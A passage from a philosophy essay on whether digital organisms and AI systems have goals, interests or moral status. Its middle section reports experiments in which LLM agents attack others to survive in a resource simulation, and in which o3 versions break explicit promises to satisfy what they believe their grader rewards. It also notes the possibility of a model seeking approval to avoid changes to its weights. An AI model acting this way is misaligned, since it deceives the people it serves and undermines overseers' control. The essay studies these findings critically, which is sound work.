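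Random generation alone never led to a takeover, however, because the strings did not interact and a self-copier had nothing to overwrite. Its ability to copy affected only the detector's score. In the soup, a self-copier can spread whether or not anyone runs a detector.

Implicit fitness does not show that a program has ends, since Bedau's clay crystals have it too. Explicit fitness, in turn, would not remove the needs of something that had them. Suppose a laboratory robot photographs colonies of bacteria each day and transfers only the reddest to a fresh dish. The bacteria would be under explicit selection for redness, but they would still have to rebuild their membranes to stay alive.

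### Jaeger's argument that algorithms have only imposed goals

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, thinks organisms differ from software because they manufacture themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that an organism's primary goal is to keep producing itself, and that nobody gave it that goal. People give an algorithm its instructions, data, target and computing environment, so any goals it has are ultimately theirs. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

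The claim that the goals come from people fits a spam filter much better than it fits Tierra's hyper-parasites or the self-copiers that nobody wrote. People supplied those programs' environment, but a laboratory also supplies bacteria with a flask and nutrients without giving them goals. Jaeger could reply that an interpreter does more than a flask because it determines what every instruction does.

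These programs may still have no goals. Jaeger's point about self-manufacture supports that conclusion better than his point about imposed goals does, because an avidian does not maintain itself through its activity.

Jaeger adds that an algorithm spends no energy on persisting and that people can store, erase and reload it indefinitely. Here he risks comparing an abstract procedure with a physical cell. People can erase a particular copy or running program, but not the algorithm itself, so the fair comparison is between one avidian and one bacterium. Butlin avoids this problem by saying that his claims about artificial agents concern implementations, not algorithms. As with the backups discussed earlier, the possibility of reloading even a single avidian does not show that it has nothing to lose.

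The link between self-manufacture and goals is also weaker than Jaeger suggests. He treats staying alive as the primary goal of every organism, and says in a footnote that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit offspring, relatives or others of their species. That explanation relies on selection. The *E. coli* that burst and poison their neighbours manufacture themselves as much as other bacteria do, so if bursting serves a goal of theirs, that goal does not come from self-manufacture alone.

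Jaeger accepts that software could emulate self-manufacture, and mentions models in which operations rewrite the program's own rules. He doubts that such a program would be alive, because computers keep software separate from hardware. The self-repairing program imagined earlier would fail his test, since it would not build its own processor. But it would be a harder case for him than an avidian, because its code would decay if it stopped acting.

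He also uses these differences to argue that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. His argument about needs does not depend on that forecast, because a system could do everything a person can do and still have nothing at stake.

### Whether training gives a network functions or goals

Butlin bases functions on selection instead of self-manufacture. He extends the selected-effects theory, arguing that learning from feedback can create functions much as natural selection does. Training keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. Suppose one unit in an EQU network is active only when both inputs are 1, and training kept it that way because this lowered the loss. On Butlin's account, the unit's function is to detect that both inputs are 1.

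The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed that a feature can get a function from natural selection, from learning through feedback, or from contributing to an organism's persistence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this idea to the training of language models.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise describes training as a form of artificial selection, but notes that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss. This difference probably doesn't affect whether training can produce functions. Wings would still be for flying even if biologists discovered that useful mutations had been unusually common among the ancestors of birds.

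A more serious difference is that gradient descent doesn't select among competing variants. The computer uses the slope of the error to work out how slightly different weights would perform, without building the networks that would have done worse. Someone who thinks that functions require competition between actual variants could deny that gradient descent produces functions, while accepting that a genetic algorithm does.

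Butlin proposes that something is an agent, and has goals, only if it learned to produce outputs because of what they contribute over a whole series of interactions. Having parts with functions is not enough, in his view. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which has patterns of activity that respond to pandas and cause it to output the label "panda". Its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next, so training could not favour an answer because of what it led to. Reinforcement learning can favour outputs in this way. In an Atari game, a move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a screen where many points are available, and a system can learn to make the move because it leads there.

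Butlin's account depends on history, as the selected-effects theory does. Suppose researchers train a system to play a game by reinforcement learning, then train another network to imitate it from a list of situations and correct moves. The two may play identically, but Butlin thinks only the original has goals. He also thinks the original keeps its goals after engineers freeze its weights, because its moves still have the same history.

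By this standard, an ordinary avidian has parts with functions but no goals, because it learns nothing during its life. A system that learned by reinforcement to build EQU circuits would have a goal, even if it had no ancestors and never copied itself. Butlin argues that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. But developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning, and a model that learned to carry out multi-step tasks this way would probably meet his condition.

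Having a goal doesn't show that reaching it is good for the system. Butlin uses "goal" to mean a standard by which a whole system's activity can succeed or fail, and says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. That standard need not include survival. Suppose a system receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches an exit that ends the run and deletes it. Its total reward is −10 if it lasts ten steps and −1 if it lasts one, so it will learn to reach the exit as soon as possible. If the designer changes the reward to +1 per step, it will learn to avoid the exit. It would be strange to conclude that this change of sign had made deletion bad for the system.

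### Language models that act as if they want to survive

Language models can talk about their own deaths, which makes people more inclined to think they have an interest in survival. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested agents run by eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They placed the agents on a 30 by 30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. An agent used one unit of energy when it stayed still and two when it moved, and gained 50 when it reached an energy source. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill one another for energy. The simulation removed any agent that ran out of energy.

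In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources on the grid. Agents run by GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and those run by Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 50%. Agents run by the other five models never attacked, and those run by Claude-3.5-Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. The percentages are consistent with six trials per model, which is a small sample. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, or one trial in six.

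In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro crossed the zone in every trial. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", because nobody had instructed the agents to survive. Later in the paper, they leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching. However, the prompt did tell each agent that if its energy dropped below zero, "you die". The researchers got similar results when they used milder words than "kill", but those words described what would happen to the victim, not to the attacking agent.

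Their explanation is that people write a great deal about staying alive, and models pick up these patterns from human text. This is plausible, but it makes the behaviour weaker evidence that a model has a stake in survival. A model that has learned to continue human writing would probably make a starving character look for food whether or not the model itself had anything to lose.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" version because its usual aggression reflected a real instinct rather than strategic play. But the agent stood to lose the same thing in both versions. The model could just as easily have adjusted its behaviour to the kind of story in the prompt.

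It is also unclear what is lost when one of these agents dies. The simulation stops querying the model for that agent's moves and no longer uses the agent's memory, which covers only its last three steps. The model's weights do not change, and the same model can run another agent immediately. Ofria's avidians, which evolved to evade deletion, are simpler, but they had no human writing to imitate. Their evasion is therefore better evidence of a goal that did not come from people, but it is not evidence that deletion was bad for them.

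Behaviour learned from reward is misleading in a different way. Højmark and colleagues studied whether language models come to favour their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, over the people they are supposed to serve. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

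They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so what the model had learned about its grader affected its behaviour much more in the late version.

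This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model track what its grader rewards, but weak evidence that the model needs reward, because "reward" is a label, like "food" in Avida. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the weights, so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. The model does not take it in and use it to build or repair itself. A model that had learned to track what its grader rewards would act as this one did whether or not a high score benefited it.

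Højmark and colleagues also distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. They cannot determine with their method which kind of model they tested. Only the second kind would have a reason to preserve itself, since it would need to survive, in the weak sense, to reach its other objective. Failing to survive would harm it only if reaching that objective was good for it.

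## Whether needs without feeling would matter morally

Even if copying itself is good for an avidian, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to let it, because showing that a thing has interests doesn't show that other people ought to give them any weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a thing has moral status if it or its interests matter to some degree for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Philosophers also call such a thing morally considerable.

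Someone who deletes a student's Avida run the week before her thesis is due wrongs the student, but it is disputed whether he also wrongs the programs. Moosavi points out that having interests is at best a necessary condition for being wronged, so proving that a maple or an avidian has interests would not prove that it can be wronged. And even if a researcher owes her programs nothing, some things could still be good or bad for them.

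### Feeling or life

Sentientists hold that only beings that can feel matter morally. In Peter Singer's version, as Mogensen (2024) summarises it in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, a being has moral standing if and only if its life can go better or worse for it, and its life can do so if and only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Joel Feinberg thought that statements about what is good for a plant are really about what is good for beings that can feel, such as the people who enjoy looking at it.

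*Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* raises a difficulty for Feinberg. Weed killer is useful to gardeners because it is bad for weeds, so "bad for the weed" can't just mean "bad for us". Basl admits this isn't decisive, since the way people talk is only a starting point. People talk about programs in the same way. Ofria wanted to get rid of his fast-copying mutants, and it is natural to say his test was bad for them.

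If sentientists are right, neither a bacterium nor an avidian has anything to lose unless it can feel, and the differences in how they maintain themselves don't matter. Basl lists three kinds of evidence that another being has a mental life: shared ancestry, a similar body and similar behaviour. A bacterium shares our ancestry but has no nervous system. An avidian has neither our ancestry nor a body like ours, and selection explains its behaviour without reference to feeling. Basl adds that sensation alone would not be enough. If a being could see colours but not like or dislike anything, we would not wrong it by showing it a red square and then leaving it in the dark.

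Biocentrists hold that a living thing's good counts morally even if it feels nothing. A bacterium qualifies on every version of this view, but an avidian qualifies only on some. Kenneth Goodpaster appealed to the tendency of plants "to maintain and heal themselves", which avidians lack. Paul Taylor would probably have excluded them as machines. Gary Varner's criterion, natural selection, would include them, but it might also include clay crystals.

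Biocentrists also have to say how much each living thing counts. A course of antibiotics kills an enormous number of bacteria, and if each counted even a thousandth as much as a dog, taking antibiotics for a sore throat would be gravely wrong. So a bacterium's interests must carry very little weight, if any. An avidian has a weaker claim to be alive and does not maintain itself, so it would be odd to give its interests more weight than a bacterium's.

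### Interests that carry no weight

Basl's "comparable welfare thesis" is that if organisms without feelings have interests based on what their parts are for, then so do machines that can't like or dislike anything. The thesis is conditional, so someone who thinks neither maples nor such machines have interests can accept it. But anyone who grants interests to maples because of their history of selection has to grant them to such machines, and presumably to avidians.

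Basl then argues that we can ignore these interests in practice, partly because people mostly use machines for their intended purposes, which rarely conflicts with the machines' interests. This reason is weak for Avida, where every birth ends another program's copying and the researcher eventually stops all copying.

Basl's main reason is that psychological interests, which depend on a being's attitudes, take priority. A person who doesn't want children may have a surgeon disable a healthy reproductive system, because the person's aims override the organs' function. To show that numbers make no difference, Basl imagines biologists who could learn something about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. He thinks the experiment would be permissible if it had no side effects. An Avida experiment does much the same thing with programs instead of trees.

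The example of the trees shows at most that a good reason outweighs a million such interests, which leaves open whether a person may destroy a million trees for fun. Basl replies that hardly anyone wants to, and that doing so would nearly always be wrong for other reasons. He also considers conflicts in which neither side has a mind, such as one between a parasitic plant and its host. Tierra had a similar conflict between parasites and hyper-parasites, and Ray could have stepped in to save the parasites. By Basl's reasoning, once Ray considered this, his own interest in the experiment would also have been at stake and would have settled the matter. Moosavi objects that it is unclear why even our weakest whims should take precedence over a machine's interests, if it has any.

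Basl's 2019 book, as Moosavi describes it, imagines the last woman on Earth deciding, shortly before she dies, whether to shut down or destroy her remaining machines. Nobody else is alive to miss them. Basl's intuition is that she has no obligation to leave them alone, which supports his view that the machines' good carries no moral weight.

Moosavi agrees that the woman does nothing wrong, but points out that this could be either because the machines' interests don't matter morally or because the machines have no interests. The case doesn't show which is true, and Moosavi thinks Basl needs to explain why real interests would be morally insignificant.

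One possible explanation is that these "interests" are needs only in the weak sense. Basl mentions philosophers who argue that what serves a thing's ends is good only relative to those ends and does not contribute to its welfare. This would explain why the woman may do as she likes. But it would also mean that the machines have no welfare, which is Moosavi's second explanation.

Basl adapted his case from an older one about the last man on Earth, who considers wiping out all remaining life that can't feel. Many people think this would be wrong. Someone who condemns the man but excuses the woman in Basl's version must see a difference between trees and machines. Perhaps trees have interests and machines don't, in which case the comparable welfare thesis is false. Or forests may have value that doesn't depend on interests. If one of the woman's machines were running Avida, people's verdicts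 would probably depend on whether they pictured a computer or a living population, so the case is weak evidence about avidians.

### What creators of artificial life might owe it

In 2000, Mark Bedau and other researchers published a list of open problems in artificial life. The last was to establish ethical principles for the field. A few years later, Thiel, Bergmann and Grey complained in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* that hardly anyone had asked whether "digital biota" belonged in the moral community. They did not claim that any did. They pointed out that laboratories follow increasingly strict rules about mice and have none to protect bacteria, and asked where digital organisms would fall.

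They suggested that if there were good reasons to take the interests of such creatures seriously, university ethics committees might have to review some experiments, as they do for research on animals. If not, ethicists should keep a "watching brief" and check from time to time whether anything had changed. They also noticed a problem with the rule that scientists should replace research animals with models where they can. If a model became complex enough to matter morally itself, replacing animals with it would not remove the ethical problem.

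Thiel and colleagues thought that anyone who creates a world with sentient inhabitants has a duty to avoid or at least minimise their suffering. They compared the complaint such creatures might make with those of Job, Milton's Adam and Frankenstein's monster. Theologians have traditionally replied that a rich world with free individuals must contain at least the possibility of evil, and Thiel and colleagues suggested that artificial life could test some of these arguments. This duty applies only to creatures that can suffer, so someone running Avida today does not have it.

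Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, consider several possible grounds for moral status, including consciousness, sentience, cognitive abilities and social relationships. They doubt that what a thing is made of should determine its moral status. They also think creators may have special obligations, like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet, because they knowingly create something vulnerable that never agreed to depend on them. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* makes the same comparison with parents. Both works treat these duties as additions to what a stranger would owe. If a stranger would owe an avidian nothing, it isn't obvious that the researcher who made it would owe it anything either.

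Witkowski and Schwitzgebel are more open than sentientists to the idea that life matters without consciousness. They point out that we wouldn't destroy microbes found on another planet as casually as we destroy the bacteria that cause pneumonia. Scientific curiosity may be the only reason, but they think it reasonable to hold that the microbes would have value apart from our purposes. If the microbes matter because the universe would lose something unique, complex and remarkable without them, some artificial life might matter for the same reason.

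This is a reason to protect a kind of thing, whether or not any individual microbe has something to lose. A cave full of rare crystals might deserve protection for the same reason. This reasoning also gives little protection to a single avidian, which may have hundreds of exact copies. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that software may be easy to copy or replace, which could make each instance less valuable. They find this troubling because people might apply the same thinking to humans seen as replaceable.

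Where a system's moral status is unclear, they recommend a policy that Schwitzgebel had proposed with Mara Garza, which is to avoid creating AIs if it is uncertain whether they would deserve the same consideration as people. Avidians are nowhere near that category, since it is uncertain whether they have any moral status at all.

### Standing without consciousness

According to some recent arguments, a being could matter morally without being conscious. One relies on the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. We keep many desires while thinking about something else, so perhaps a being that was never conscious could also have desires, and its life could then go well or badly.

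Mogensen objects to this version. If a desire is only a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about, then companies have desires, yet few people think a company matters for its own sake. He argues that the desires relevant to welfare involve some positive emotion or similar state directed at what is desired. Someone who reluctantly goes to a dull meeting out of duty is motivated to go, but going isn't good for him in this way.

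He then argues that emotions might occur without consciousness. Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces did not change how people said they felt, but changed how much of a drink thirsty people poured and drank. Critics reply that the participants may have had faint conscious feelings that they failed to report.

Mogensen also discusses a story by the philosopher Shelly Kagan about a planet of robots that have families and make art but are not conscious. A scientist catches a small robot to cut it open, and its mother begs for its life. Kagan thinks cutting it open would be wrong because the robots are agents with preferences about their own lives. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks we are responding to the robots' apparent emotions. He doesn't give the story much weight because it is hard to imagine desperate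 pleading with no feeling behind it.

Fruit flies show what evidence of emotion might look like in a simple creature. When researchers repeatedly simulated a predator passing overhead, flies moved and hopped more with each pass, and took tens of seconds to calm down. The passes also affected whether hungry flies stayed near food. A drug that reduces anxiety in people made flies more willing to explore open spaces. Ofria's programs stopped copying when they read certain numbers, but there is no sign of a lasting state that grew with the threat and influenced other behaviour.

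Even a program with such a state might not have emotions, because many theories hold that emotions involve monitoring one's own body. Mogensen raises this as an obstacle for language models, though he allows that such theories may be too closely tied to animals. The same obstacle also applies to avidians.

A second paper, *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025), argues that a being could have moral standing even if nothing was good or bad for it. Mogensen uses David Chalmers's example of "Vulcans", conscious beings who have intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain or emotion. To him, it seems monstrous to kill any number of them to give a hamster a juicy berry. He has the same reaction when he imagines a world where nobody else values Vulcans, which suggests that they don't matter only because others value them. He thinks they matter because they are autonomous, meaning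 that they govern their lives by rational reflection. Consciousness alone isn't enough, he thinks, because a sea creature whose whole mental life was one low, unchanging tone would have little or no claim on us. He leaves open whether autonomy requires consciousness.

Mogensen worries that it may be a kind of prejudice to grant that unconscious beings have interests and then ignore those interests. This is a problem for Basl, who thinks things without minds have interests, but less so for Singer, who thinks they have none. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, Mogensen said he found it intuitive that the interests of an unconscious being might count for much less, but was unsure whether to believe it.

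An avidian has no emotions, as far as anyone can tell, and does not reflect on what to do, so none of these arguments applies to it. But they do show that consciousness may not be the only thing to look for in more complicated programs.

### Ending a run of two million programs

Suppose a researcher is running a grid of two million avidians and wants the computer for something else. The table shows what she may do on each view, and how the programs would have to change for the answer to be different.

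| What counts morally | May she end the run? | What change in the programs would matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Yes | Evidence that they have good or bad experiences |
| The good of things that maintain themselves | Yes, because avidians don't | Code that decays unless the programs work to repair it |
| The good of things that natural selection has shaped | Yes, if she has a reason, and a modest one is probably enough | Attitudes or feelings, which would give them weightier interests |
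| Psychological interests only, as Basl holds | Yes, even on a whim | The capacity to like or dislike what happens to them |
| Unique and remarkable forms of life | Yes, though she may have reason to keep a copy | Complexity or novelty that made losing them a greater loss |
| Desires backed by emotion | Yes | Lasting states that work as fear or enjoyment does in animals |
| Autonomy | Yes | The ability to reflect on reasons and act on the result |

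Stopping the experiment is less serious than the number of programs makes it sound. If programs reproduce as fast as the ancestor in the EQU experiment, each does so about once every six updates, and each birth overwrites a program. So if the researcher leaves the computer running, about two million avidians will disappear in the next six updates anyway, and around 32 billion over 100,000 updates. If the end of an avidian were a serious loss to it, running the experiment would be far worse than stopping it. Stopping also means that no program will copy itself again, but even that would be reversible if the researcher saved the run to disk.

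Self-repair would change the answer only for people who think self-maintenance is enough to give something interests that count. They would have to treat the programs somewhat like bacteria, which laboratories throw away every day. Feeling would make a much larger difference. If the programs could suffer, the researcher would need to consider, both before starting the run and during it, whether their lives were mostly bad. If they were, ending the run might be the kindest thing she could do.
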